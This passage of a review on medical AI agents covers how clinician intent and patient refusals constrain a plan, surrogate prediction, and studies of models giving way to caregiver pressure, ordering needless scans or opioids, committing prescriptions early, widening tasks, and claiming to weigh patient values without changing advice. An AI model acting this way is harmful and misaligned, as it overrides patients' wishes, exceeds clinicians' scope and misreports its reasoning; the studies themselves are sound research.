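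Recommending palliative care was not wrong in itself. A good oncologist might recommend it too, while admitting that it goes against what the patient has asked for and leaving the question open. The death in the second version does not prove that treatment was a mistake, because a patient can knowingly take a bad gamble. Neither ending includes a conversation, which might have revealed that the patient wants to live until a grandchild is born, or believes that palliative care means being abandoned, when in fact patients can have it alongside chemotherapy. The agent here also plans less treatment than the patient wants, whereas the usual worry is that planning will be too aggressive.

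Bisson and colleagues propose that people be able to override an agent and that high-risk or irreversible steps trigger human intervention. They also propose structured preference profiles, built from advance directives, surveys of values and optional questionnaires about ethical views, and updated with the patient's feedback as circumstances change. The updating matters most because the agent in this case already had the patient's stated wish, and a form containing the same wish would not have included the patient's reasons for it. A profile is also useful only if the agent's advice responds to it, and researchers have begun to measure that response.

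### Preferences that change or do not exist yet

Searching the record for a preference assumes the patient already has one. Mrs. Lind may never have compared a bleed with a stroke, and may form a view only when someone explains what each would probably mean for her. Information can also change an existing preference. Mulley and colleagues noted that fewer men with benign prostate disease wanted surgery once they understood that it could affect their sex lives.

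Preferences can change within an afternoon. Sim and colleagues ran workshops in which 15 people considered five imagined medical crises, and nine of them changed at least one stated preference. What they valued in daily life stayed fairly stable, but their goals of care, meaning the overall aim of treatment, and their tolerance for pain and cost changed more. One woman lowered her tolerance ratings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 out of 10 after a scenario about long dependency and a nursing home. Sim and colleagues also point out that people often complete an advance care plan once and seldom revise it, and that clinicians frequently cannot retrieve a form filled in elsewhere. An agent that finds a plan should check its date and what the patient knew when they signed it.

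### Surrogates and preference prediction

When a patient loses capacity, a surrogate, usually a relative, often speaks for them and is supposed to say what the patient would have chosen. Sim and colleagues report that surrogates get this wrong in about a third of cases. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients and surrogates separately answered questions about hypothetical treatments. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time, and were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

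Real emergencies are probably harder. One man in the workshops knew his mother wanted a quiet death, but he panicked in her last hours and told the doctor the wrong thing.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a computer could help by predicting a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. Critics replied that this treats a patient as a sample of their age group or religion. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that uses a language model trained on the patient's own emails, posts and past medical decisions. Surrogates would use its predictions as a second opinion, and the patient would ideally have agreed to this in advance.

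The personalised version addresses the objection to group averages but raises others. People rarely write emails about how they want to die, and they write differently to an employer than to a sister. Building the model also requires handing over a great deal of private text. Its predictions are difficult to check because the patients who need them can no longer correct them, though developers could test the model on people who still have capacity. Some patients would also rather have their family decide, even if the family guesses wrong, and a more accurate prediction would not satisfy that wish.

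Sim and colleagues provide some evidence on how well a simpler approach might work. They built a prototype called ACPAgent on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train it as their stand-in for decisions about resuscitation. Participants entered what they valued in daily life, their goals of care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They worked through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each scenario, they made a choice, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and gave feedback that was used in the next round.

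Participants accepted 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%), but in nine of those 65 the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen. The agent therefore correctly predicted participants' own choices 56 times out of 75, or about 75%. That is somewhat better than the surrogates in the 2006 review, but the scenarios and the people were different, the sample was tiny, and the agent had just asked participants about their values.

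The nine reversals could mean that the agent's reasoning helped people see what they really wanted, and one woman said it had given her words for what she was feeling. The reversals could equally mean that a fluent argument talked people out of their own views. Another participant complained that the agent was too agreeable and never challenged anyone. Patients who can still speak can check whether a new view is really their own by sleeping on it or talking to someone, but an unconscious patient could not correct an agent acting for them. Several participants wanted a doctor or relative to keep the final say, although one trusted the agent more than either.

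### When a relative speaks for the patient

Suppose Mrs. Lind's son messages the agent to say that his mother should never take a blood thinner again. As long as she has capacity, the decision is hers. Her son may know useful things, such as how often she forgets her tablets, but the agent should not treat his fear of another bleed as her refusal. If she loses capacity, his job is to report what she would want. If nobody knows, the decision has to rest on her best interests. People disagree about those too, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that they disagree most sharply over life-saving treatment for children.

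In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advisers still recommend appropriate care when a caregiver asks for something worse. They built 450 cases from clinical guidelines and reference works, 150 each for older adults, children and animals. Each case paired a recommended action with an inferior one. A simulated caregiver then spent up to five turns discussing the case with a model playing a doctor or vet. Each conversation had 13 versions, which varied the caregiver's wishes and manner but kept the patient's medical facts the same. Another model judged whether the advice was still appropriate.

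When the caregiver asked a neutral question, all but the weakest of the six main models gave appropriate advice in at least 88% of cases. In the cases it first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol gave inappropriate advice by the fifth turn 3.9% of the time when the follow-up questions were neutral and 33.9% of the time when the caregiver wanted the inferior action. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 19.3% and 70.2%. Across the models, the increase ranged from 10 to 51 percentage points. An emotional or authoritative manner had much less effect when the caregiver did not also ask for the inferior action.

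Mishra and colleagues also compared requests from patients with requests from their adult children, using 112 cases in which an older patient could plausibly have sought advice in person. Requests for an inferior option raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when they came from the patient and 33.4 points when they came from an adult child, a difference well within chance. The models seldom tried to find out what the patient wanted. When a caregiver pressed for the inferior option, they asked about the patient's wishes, or advised checking them, in only 12.6% of the replies where the advice first went wrong. Even in conversations where the advice stayed sound, they did so in only 17.5% of final replies.

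The low rate of asking is more worrying than the finding that models gave way equally to patients and relatives. The second finding is harder to interpret because some of the inferior actions meant going without recommended care, which a capable patient is entitled to do. A doctor can accept a patient's refusal without endorsing it, but a relative's request does not carry the same authority.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample of the conversations also saw more failures when the caregiver pushed, but they found increases of 20 and 17 points, while the automatic judge found 47 on the same sample. The conversations were simulated, with a caregiver who never gave up, so the results do not show how often this happens in practice. The models also only gave advice and could not access an EHR or place orders. In the children's cases, an instruction to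 put the patient's care first cut Claude Sonnet 5's failures from 57% to 42%, which helped but left most of them in place.

### When the clinician and the patient want different things

Patients do not always voice a conflict with their doctor. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes a fictional 16-year-old, Alex, whose kidney disease calls for a strict low-salt diet. The clinician wants to protect his kidneys over the long term, his parent wants him to comply and stay safe, and Alex wants to eat what his friends eat. At the clinic, he and his parent agree to the diet without raising concerns. Within weeks he is eating crisps after practice and downplaying it at home. His parent asks a chatbot for meal plans, but the plans suit neither the family's budget nor its usual food.

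An agent that treated the agreement at the clinic as Alex's preference would plan more monitoring and reminders, and would probably make the tension worse. Chung and colleagues suggest an agent that all three can see and use. Before a visit, it would record what Alex eats and when the diet is hardest to keep. During the visit, it would show how his blood pressure might change if he followed the diet fully or only partly. The clinician would keep authority over the medical decision. They have not tested this proposal, but it addresses the cause of the failure, which was that nobody had asked Alex what he could accept.

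Open conflicts are easier to handle. If Mrs. Lind refuses an anticoagulant that her doctor intends to restart, the agent should leave the drug out of the plan and tell the doctor, who can check that she understands the risk of stroke. The doctor may try to persuade her but may not restart the drug without her consent. If she wants to restart it today and her doctor intends to wait, the agent should not restart it, because her wish is not a prescription, but it should tell the doctor and the specialist what she wants. They may not know that she fears a stroke more than a bleed, and if both dates are medically acceptable, her fear is a good reason for the doctor to choose the earlier one.

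## How intent and preferences limit a plan

An agent has to compare possible plans and pick one. The clinician's intent and the patient's preferences can rule out a plan or change how well it scores against the others.

Let *C* be the set of plans within the scope the clinician has given the agent, and *R* the set of plans that contain nothing the patient has refused. The agent should then choose

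*best plan = arg max V(p), for p in C ∩ R*

which means the plan *p* with the highest expected value *V* among those that belong to both sets. If no plan belongs to both, the agent should return the decision to the clinician and the patient.

Mrs. Lind's doctor wanted the agent to chase the specialist's reply and arrange follow-up. *C* therefore contains plans for doing that, but none that restarts the anticoagulant, however highly the agent values a restart. Suppose instead that the doctor had told the agent to start an anticoagulant before discharge, and Mrs. Lind had refused all anticoagulants. Every plan in *C* would include an anticoagulant and no plan in *R* would, so the agent would have no plan to choose from. It should report this and not compromise with, for example, a low dose, because her refusal covers that too.

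### Hard constraints, soft constraints and weights

A hard constraint rules out a plan whatever its expected benefit, while a soft constraint counts against a plan but can be outweighed. If Mrs. Lind dislikes blood tests, a drug that needs frequent monitoring scores lower. A weight specifies how much one outcome matters relative to another, such as how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke. Hard constraints determine what is in *C* and *R*, and soft constraints and weights enter the calculation of *V*.

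*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in its design for an agent that manages chronic disease. The agent uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward, and it is rewarded for getting blood pressure or blood sugar under control quickly. Separate software enforces patient consent and limits on when and how often the agent may contact someone, so the agent cannot break these rules to earn more reward. If the agent had to enforce them itself, any flaw in what it had learned could become a safety failure.

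Singh and colleagues also remove actions that are unlikely to happen, such as a referral to a clinic the patient cannot reach. Nobody has refused such an action, and a hospital could make it possible by arranging a taxi. An agent should therefore record "cannot get there" separately from "does not want it". Otherwise, poorer patients may be offered fewer options for reasons unrelated to their wishes.

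### Mrs. Lind's numbers

Suppose the specialist replies that Mrs. Lind could reasonably take the drug or stay off it. The drug would lower her yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 3% but raise her yearly risk of a major bleed from 2% to 6% (these figures are invented).

If a stroke is *w* times as bad as a bleed, the expected harm per 100 such patients a year, counted in bleeds, is 3*w* + 6 with the drug and 5*w* + 2 without it. The drug is better only when *w* is greater than 2.

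| *w* | Harm with the drug | Harm without it | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | No drug |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | Equal |
| 3 | 15 | 17 | Drug |
| 10 | 36 | 52 | Drug, unless she refuses it |

The threshold of 2 is the number of extra bleeds the drug causes (four) divided by the number of strokes it prevents (two). The better choice therefore depends on the medical risks as well as on her values. If her stomach healed and her bleeding risk on the drug fell to 4%, the threshold would drop to 1. A patient with *w* = 1.5 would then do better on the drug, although her values had not changed.

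At *w* = 10, the drug scores far better than staying off it, but if Mrs. Lind refuses the drug, staying off it is the only option left. She can refuse it and still fear strokes. She may have watched her husband die of a bleed while taking the same drug, and a sum of strokes and bleeds doesn't account for that experience.

The last row also shows why a refusal has to be a hard constraint. Suppose a developer instead treated it as a penalty of 10 bleeds on any plan that includes the drug. The agent would respect her refusal at *w* = 3, where the drug is better by only 2, but override it at *w* = 10, where the drug is better by 16. A larger penalty would only raise the value of *w* at which the agent overrides her.

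### Finding out a patient's weight

Researchers have measured *w* in patients. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* reports a discrete-choice experiment, in which researchers infer the weights from people's choices between hypothetical treatments. The 152 patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull. The 164 physicians had different weights.

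A weight of 2.6 would favour the drug for Mrs. Lind, but strokes vary in severity. *Patients' Perceptions of Atrial Fibrillation, Stroke Risk, and Oral Anticoagulation Treatment* cites a Canadian study in which patients saw a minor stroke as slightly worse than a major bleed and a moderate stroke as virtually equivalent to death. If half of Mrs. Lind's possible strokes were minor, with a weight of 1.2, and half were disabling, with a weight of 2.6, the average weight would be 1.9 and staying off the drug would be slightly better.

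Published weights also differ widely. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* cites a study of how much extra risk of a non-major bleed patients would accept to cut their risk of a disabling stroke by one percentage point. Americans would accept 6.3 points and Japanese patients 2.2. Yet patients in the Japanese experiment rated a disabling stroke 16 times as important as a non-major bleed, which taken at face value implies they would accept 16 points. Because the weights differ so much, an agent should not take one from a single paper and apply it to Mrs. Lind.

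It is better to ask Mrs. Lind. *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes the probability trade-off method. An interviewer uses picture boards to explain strokes, bleeds and the inconvenience of treatment, then asks whether the person would take the drug at given risks. The interviewer can find the weight the person gives a stroke relative to a bleed by changing one risk until the answer changes. If the highest bleeding risk Mrs. Lind would accept on the drug is 8%, then 3*w* + 8 = 5*w* + 2, and her *w* is 3.

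According to *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation*, if doctors went by patients' preferences alone, fewer patients would take anticoagulants than guidelines recommend. The review treats this as a possible cause of undertreatment that better information could change. That is reasonable for the many patients who do not know that atrial fibrillation causes strokes. But a patient who understands the risks and has a *w* of 1.5 is not undertreated if she stays off the drug, even if an agent that follows guidelines would flag her case as a gap in care.

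### What asking is worth

Suppose 40% of patients in Mrs. Lind's position have *w* = 1.5 and 60% have *w* = 3. If a hospital treats them all alike without asking, its better choice is to give everyone the drug. This suits the 60%, but it raises the other 40%'s expected harm from 9.5 to 10.5. The policy therefore adds 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bleed-equivalents of expected harm per 100 patients a year compared with asking each patient and following the answer. Giving nobody the drug would add 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

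Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, developed a framework for this kind of calculation. Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues (2015) used a related measure for differences in medical risk, comparing individualised care with a rule to treat everyone or no one. A hospital would need both kinds of information, because the right choice for Mrs. Lind depends on her risks and her preferences.

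A gain of 0.4 is small. Avoiding the equivalent of one bleed in the following year would take 250 conversations, or about 42 hours if each lasted ten minutes. But people often take anticoagulants for years, and if the risks and weights stayed the same for five years, 50 conversations would be enough. The doctor also needs the patient's consent to restart the drug, so much of this time would be spent anyway.

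Guessing a patient's preferences is a poor substitute for asking about them. If someone estimates each patient's weight and misclassifies a quarter of each group, the errors reduce the benefit by 0.25 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.4, which cancels the whole gain. In the 2006 review of surrogates, relatives guessed wrong about a third of the time. The review covered different decisions, but a relative or an agent with that error rate here would do worse than a rule that gave everyone the drug.

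### Showing the best treatment for every weight

The usual way to build preferences into planning software is a weighted sum of outcomes, like the one for Mrs. Lind. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) classifies this as an a priori method because someone has to supply the weights before the software searches for a solution.

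Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, instead work out the best treatment for every possible weight. For each treatment they ask, "What range of preferences makes this action a good choice?" With Mrs. Lind's two options, a graph of harm against *w* has two straight lines that cross at *w* = 2. Each additional treatment adds a line, and the software keeps the best treatment at each weight.

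Chronic illness makes this harder because the value of a first drug depends partly on what the doctor will try if it fails. Lizotte and colleagues therefore start with the last decision and work backwards, using

*Qₜ(s, a, δ) = rₜ(s, a, δ) + E[max Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′, δ)]*

Here *Q* is the value of giving treatment *a* at stage *t* to a patient in condition *s* whose preferences are *δ*. The first term, *r*, is the immediate result, scored with those preferences. The second is the value of what follows if the doctor then picks the best next treatment *a′* for the same *δ*, averaged over the conditions *s′* the patient may end up in.

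They applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, and weighed symptoms against weight gain. As a first treatment, olanzapine was best if only symptoms mattered and ziprasidone if only weight gain did. Two of the five drugs, perphenazine and quetiapine, were not best for anyone. A doctor can also see when a patient is close to the point where the recommendation changes, and cost or the dosing schedule might then be a reasonable basis for choosing.

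Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, pointed out two weaknesses in this approach. It assumes that a patient's preferences stay the same, although experiencing a drug's side effects may change them. It also discards moderate options. Suppose one drug scores 9 for symptoms and 1 for side effects, another scores 1 and 9, and a third scores 4.9 on both. At equal weights the first two average 5, and at any other weights one of them scores even higher, so the third drug is never chosen, even though many patients would prefer it.

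Their alternative drops a drug only if another is at least as good on every outcome and clearly better on one. In the CATIE data, this raised the average number of first treatments offered from 2.3 to 4.3 out of five, even after they removed drugs that gained little on one outcome and lost a lot on another. A list that long leaves the patient free to choose but gives the doctor little guidance.

In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhong and Wang estimate weights from a questionnaire that patients answer at each stage of treatment. They give the example of a student with epilepsy who accepts a higher risk of seizures, and gives up driving, to keep a clear head for studying. After moving to the suburbs, the student needs to drive and reverses the decision.

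In simulations with two treatments and 1,000 patients, their method found the better treatment for 96.6% of patients, compared with 77.3% for an earlier method. The test was favourable because the simulated patients answered the questionnaire according to the same kind of statistical model the method assumes. The method uses the answers to learn which treatment suits which kind of patient, but then assigns treatments by patient characteristics alone. Two patients with the same characteristics would get the same recommendation even if they gave opposite answers, so the method cannot yet give Mrs. Lind a different recommendation from a similar woman who fears bleeds more.

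Other systems let the user set the weights when asking for a recommendation. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, compared three such systems with three fixed-weight systems on intensive care records, and concluded that the best adjustable one was more flexible. The evidence that it gave better results is weaker. When survival had at least 80% of the weight, one of their two measures favoured a fixed-weight system, and the other had very wide margins of error. Adjustable weights also protect patients only if the weighted goals include something they care about, and the study's other goal was a shorter hospital stay, which may matter more to the hospital than to the patient.

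### Offering several near-equivalent options

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) leaves the patient's preferences out of the calculation and lets people apply them afterwards. The software learns a set-valued policy, which offers the clinician several near-best treatments. A treatment qualifies if its expected value is at least (1 − *ζ*) times the best achievable value, where *ζ* is the margin. The calculation assumes that people will pick the worst option offered at every later step, because several small losses can add up to a large one.

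Tang and colleagues tested the idea on the records of 20,940 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours the software chose among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, with patient survival as its only goal. With a 5% margin, half of the patient conditions it distinguished had more than one acceptable treatment. The estimated value of the policy fell from about 92 to between 84 and 90, depending on how they measured it. They caution that such estimates from past records are unreliable.

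For some patients, very high doses of both treatments came out as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference to survival. The choice still matters to the patient and family, because one option may mean a last day of intensive treatment and the other a quieter death. A clinician should therefore treat it as a question about goals of care.

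An agent should also apply refusals before it draws up the list. Suppose it scores Mrs. Lind's options as 100 minus the expected harm. At *w* = 3, the drug scores 85 and no drug scores 83, so a 5% margin keeps both. At *w* = 10, the scores are 64 and 48, so only the drug stays on the list. If the agent removed the refused drug only at this point, the list would be empty, even though staying off the drug is allowed.

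### How constraints fail

The formula works only if *C* and *R* are right. In Mrs. Lind's case, nobody recorded the reason for the pause, so the agent wrongly includes a restart in *C*. With a weight of 2.6 it would choose the drug, and a more accurate weight might only make it more confident. The same can happen with the chronic disease agent that Singh and colleagues describe. If a patient's blood pressure does not improve meaningfully for about eight weeks, the agent increases contact and raises the case's priority for the doctor. But a doctor may have accepted a higher pressure because stronger treatment made the patient faint. Unless someone recorded that decision, the agent will keep pursuing the old target.

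An agent can also read a constraint too literally. Suppose Mrs. Lind used to take apixaban, and her doctor writes "do not restart apixaban". An agent that plans warfarin instead has followed the wording but defeated its purpose, since warfarin is also an anticoagulant. An agent can misread a patient's request in the same way, as with the chemotherapy in the case from Bisson and colleagues.

An agent can also read a constraint too broadly. If Mrs. Lind has refused resuscitation, meaning an attempt to restart her heart, she may still want antibiotics for pneumonia. An agent that takes her refusal as a general wish for less treatment would leave them out. This error is hard to notice because the doctor never sees the plan that was ruled out. The agent could name the best plan it ruled out and the constraint that excluded it, so that the doctor can check whether Mrs. Lind meant to refuse that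 plan.

Constraints also go out of date. If Mrs. Lind refused the drug when her bleeding risk was 6%, she might answer differently once it falls to 4%. The agent should point out the change and suggest that her doctor ask her again, but the drug stays out of the plan unless she changes her mind. A doctor's pause can go out of date too, once the specialist has replied.

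## Overly aggressive planning and the evidence for it

Planning is overly aggressive when an agent proposes more treatment, takes on a wider task or commits sooner than the clinician or patient would endorse. Dinc and Ardic warned about this but cited no evidence. Other researchers have measured parts of it, mostly in simulations and mostly with models that only give advice.

Whether a plan is overly aggressive depends on whether the patient and clinician would endorse it, not on how much treatment it includes. Third-line chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer is aggressive care, but an agent that plans it is not overly aggressive if the patient wants it and a reasonable oncologist would offer it.

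### More treatment, a wider task or faster commitment

Suppose Mrs. Lind's agent reads about her stomach bleed and plans a repeat endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach), a panel of clotting tests and a scan for hidden cancer. A doctor could justify each of these from a textbook, but the plan includes too much testing, and she may need none of it. At 82 she faces some risk from the sedation, and the scan may well find something harmless that leads to more tests.

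An agent can also take on too much work. If Mrs. Lind's agent chases the specialist's reply but also stops her sleeping tablets, moves an appointment to another clinic and messages her son about the bleed, it has widened the task, even if each change is sensible. Messaging her son may also breach her confidentiality.

The agent may also commit too early. Suppose the specialist replies that Mrs. Lind can restart the anticoagulant, and the agent sends a prescription to her pharmacy within a minute, before her doctor has read the reply or anyone has asked her whether she wants to restart it. The drug may be the right choice, but if the specialist overlooked a recent kidney test, her doctor has no chance to notice before she takes the first dose.

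A study of written advice can show that an agent recommends too much treatment or testing, but researchers have to let the agent act to see whether it commits too early.

### Why agents plan too much

Medical AI's tendency to favor tests and drugs probably comes partly from medicine itself. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a survey on which preventive services to raise with two patients, which 137 primary care physicians had answered in 2017. The models ranked the services much as the physicians had, with an average correlation of 0.83. Where physicians were divided, 38% of them gave high priority to advice on diet, exercise or weight, compared with 8.8% of the physicians the models simulated. The models therefore exaggerated doctors' existing tendency to favor tests and drugs over such advice. However, several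 models chose fewer services than the physicians did, so this was not simply a preference for more care of every kind.

Models also give in to requests, as doctors do. Mishra and colleagues found that models did this with caregivers, and *SycoEval-EM* (2026) reports a test in which simulated emergency patients pressed models for care they did not need. On average, the models agreed to 44% of requests for CT scans and 27% of requests for opioids. The suggested explanation for the difference is that an opioid can do obvious harm soon, whereas the harms of a needless scan, such as radiation and incidental findings, are delayed and uncertain.

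A second cause is a goal that counts only what is easy to measure. An EHR records deaths, blood pressures and lengths of stay, but seldom how much a patient dreads another week in hospital. If the agent's goal leaves out a burden, the agent treats that burden as zero. An agent that counted only strokes would choose the anticoagulant for Mrs. Lind, however much it raised her risk of bleeding.

Telling a model how bad each mistake is may not be enough to correct this. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models the details of 768 women and asked whether each woman was at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts used three wordings and described a missed case as anywhere from one-twentieth to 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A sensible model would flag more women as high risk the worse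 a missed case was relative to a false alarm. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both of the study's tests for this. When the prompt didn't say how bad each mistake was, one of the smaller models flagged 51% of the women who did not have diabetes.

These were 2024 models with at most 70 billion parameters, and current ones may do better. But the result suggests that an agent could record that Mrs. Lind considers a stroke three times as bad as a bleed and still give the same advice it would have given without knowing this.

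Missing context is a third cause. A doctor who lacks an important fact would normally ask for it or wait. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when given the patient's full history, and in 13.8% when given only 20% of it. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that audit care by searching hospital records. In some of its 750 cases, the evidence is missing or ambiguous, so the right answer is to defer. Every system gave firm verdicts in cases where it should have deferred.

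This kind of overconfidence can lead to too little care as well as too much. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for a medical AI company, worry mainly about a model that sends home a patient with bleeding around the brain because it never asked how suddenly the headache began.

Finally, an early error can grow as a plan proceeds, as Baydili and colleagues warned. Once Mrs. Lind's agent has mistaken the pause in her drug for an oversight, it may draft the order, schedule blood tests, write her a leaflet and send her family doctor a letter saying that she is back on treatment. Each step follows sensibly from the one before. The next agent or doctor may then take the letter as evidence that somebody decided to restart the drug. Sivanathan and colleagues note that models can favour an answer once they have committed to it, which makes an agent less likely to recheck its first step.

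### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, is a well-known example of medical software with a single measurable goal. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions for sepsis to choose doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, every four hours. Its score depended only on whether the patient survived. It earned 100 points if the patient lived and lost 100 if the patient died.

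On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In a separate set of 79,073 admissions, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. However, those patients may have differed from the rest in ways the records did not capture.

Critics soon questioned whether such results were reliable. Russell Jeter and colleagues published a reply in 2019 that examined the doses the system proposed for individual patients. Omer Gottesman and colleagues, who worked on similar sepsis software, had pointed out in 2018 that estimates from past records may depend on the few patients whose treatment matched the software's policy throughout.

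Gottesman and colleagues also noticed that the software tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients intensively, and many die anyway. The data included almost no untreated patients, so the software estimated that an option almost nobody had tried might be better than one that often ended in death.

Pursuing a single goal can therefore lead to under-treatment as well as over-treatment. The AI Clinician may not have recommended reckless treatment. In 2022 Paul Festor and colleagues, including some of the system's developers, reported that it made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of four predefined scenarios. A more basic limitation was that its reward did not account for patients who would rather have a comfortable last day than a small chance of surviving weeks of intensive care.

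### Do language models recommend too much care?

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians. For each case, the study asked whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. It took the majority vote of three physicians as the right answer.

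Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The gap often grew when the researchers rewrote a case in more emotional or hesitant language that was meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. GPT-4o matched the majority vote in 91.7% of its original decisions, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient used colourful language.

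To check whether the rewriting had changed the cases in a medically important way, Gourabathina and colleagues looked only at cases in which the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. The physicians' accuracy barely changed on these cases, but GPT-4o's still fell by 3.6 points and the worst model's by 14.2.

These models are now several generations old. The comparison also favours the physicians, because the standard came from their own votes. If doctors in general order too many tests, a standard based on their votes will hide some of the excess. This objection applies less to the finding that tone affects the recommendation, because an anxious patient may need more reassurance, but the way she writes is not a reason to order a scan.

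Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be generally helpful and harmless but seldom to weigh clinical trade-offs. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Basu's experiment on patient values

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), Sanjay Basu asked whether models recommend more or less aggressive care depending on which the patient wants. Basu drew two short cases from care workers' notes on patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

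Each of four models was given each case under 13 conditions, for a total of 104 trials. One condition stated no patient preference. Each of the other 12 added a sentence from the patient, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." These sentences formed opposing pairs about autonomy, quality or length of life, risk, treatment burden, cost, and natural or conventional remedies. The model then made a recommendation and rated the recommendation's aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

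Eight of the 12 sentences implied more or less aggressive care, such as less aggressive care for a patient who puts safety first. The other four concerned autonomy and treatment burden, and for these Basu expected the number of options or the complexity of the plan to change.

| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average shift in points | Share of the possible 4-point shift | Shifts in the expected direction |
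|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |

Two of the four models were conservative by default, so the experiment does not support the idea that all language models lean towards intervention. It suggests that a hospital's choice of model could affect how much treatment its agent plans. GPT-5.2's default also varied with the case. It scored 4 for the patient with chest discomfort and 3 for the patient with cancer, while Claude scored 2 for both.

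Every model reported acknowledging the patient's values in every trial that stated any, but average scores moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu regards this mismatch as a form of misalignment, because a doctor who reads that the model considered the patient's wishes may assume that they changed the advice. The article describes the shift as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but its own index gives 13% to 27%. The smaller figures seem to come from dividing by four twice.

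Even the corrected percentages understate how responsive the models were. The average includes the four sentences that implied no particular direction. A model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point, so it could not have shifted by four. Some preferences also should not change the advice much. For example, a patient with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whether or not cost is a concern.

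The pattern for quality of life is harder to explain away. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible, Claude and Gemini each raised their scores by two points. When the patient put quality of life first, Claude lowered its score by half a point and Gemini did not lower its score, although it could have gone one point lower. GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to the quality-of-life preference, lowering its score by one point, than to the preference for a longer life, for which it raised its score by half a point.

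Basu calls the study a pilot. It used only two cases, and each model answered each version once. The models also rated how aggressive their own plans were, and no clinician checked whether a plan rated 4 involved more treatment than one rated 3. A model could have changed its plan without changing its score, or the reverse.

Basu then tried six changes to the instructions on GPT-5.2, using only the chest discomfort case. Asking the model to score each option against several criteria or to state its default values first raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four of eight to five. Worked examples and a request to explain what it would advise a patient with opposite values made the shifts larger, but no more of them went in the expected direction. Asking the model to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift.

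The sixth change added a second pass in which the model acted as an ethics auditor. It had no effect, but the test was not fair because the model that made the recommendation never received the auditor's comments. None of the six changes had a statistically significant effect. The experiment used only one case and one model, so it could have missed a useful improvement and is weak evidence that better instructions cannot work. Basu mainly wanted to provide data for proposed labels that would disclose a model's default values.

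### AMIE's plans in a real clinic

Evidence from real patients is rarer. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients with urgent care appointments described their problem to AMIE by text chat up to five days beforehand. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one. AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, whereas in an earlier simulated trial it had given its diagnoses and management plans only to a supervising physician. It also wrote a management plan, which the researchers did not show to patients or clinicians.

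The researchers compared these plans with those of the clinicians, mostly physicians, who then saw the patients. For each of the 98 patients who completed both steps, three physicians rated the two plans without being told which was which. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004), but their ratings of how appropriate and safe the plans were did not differ significantly.

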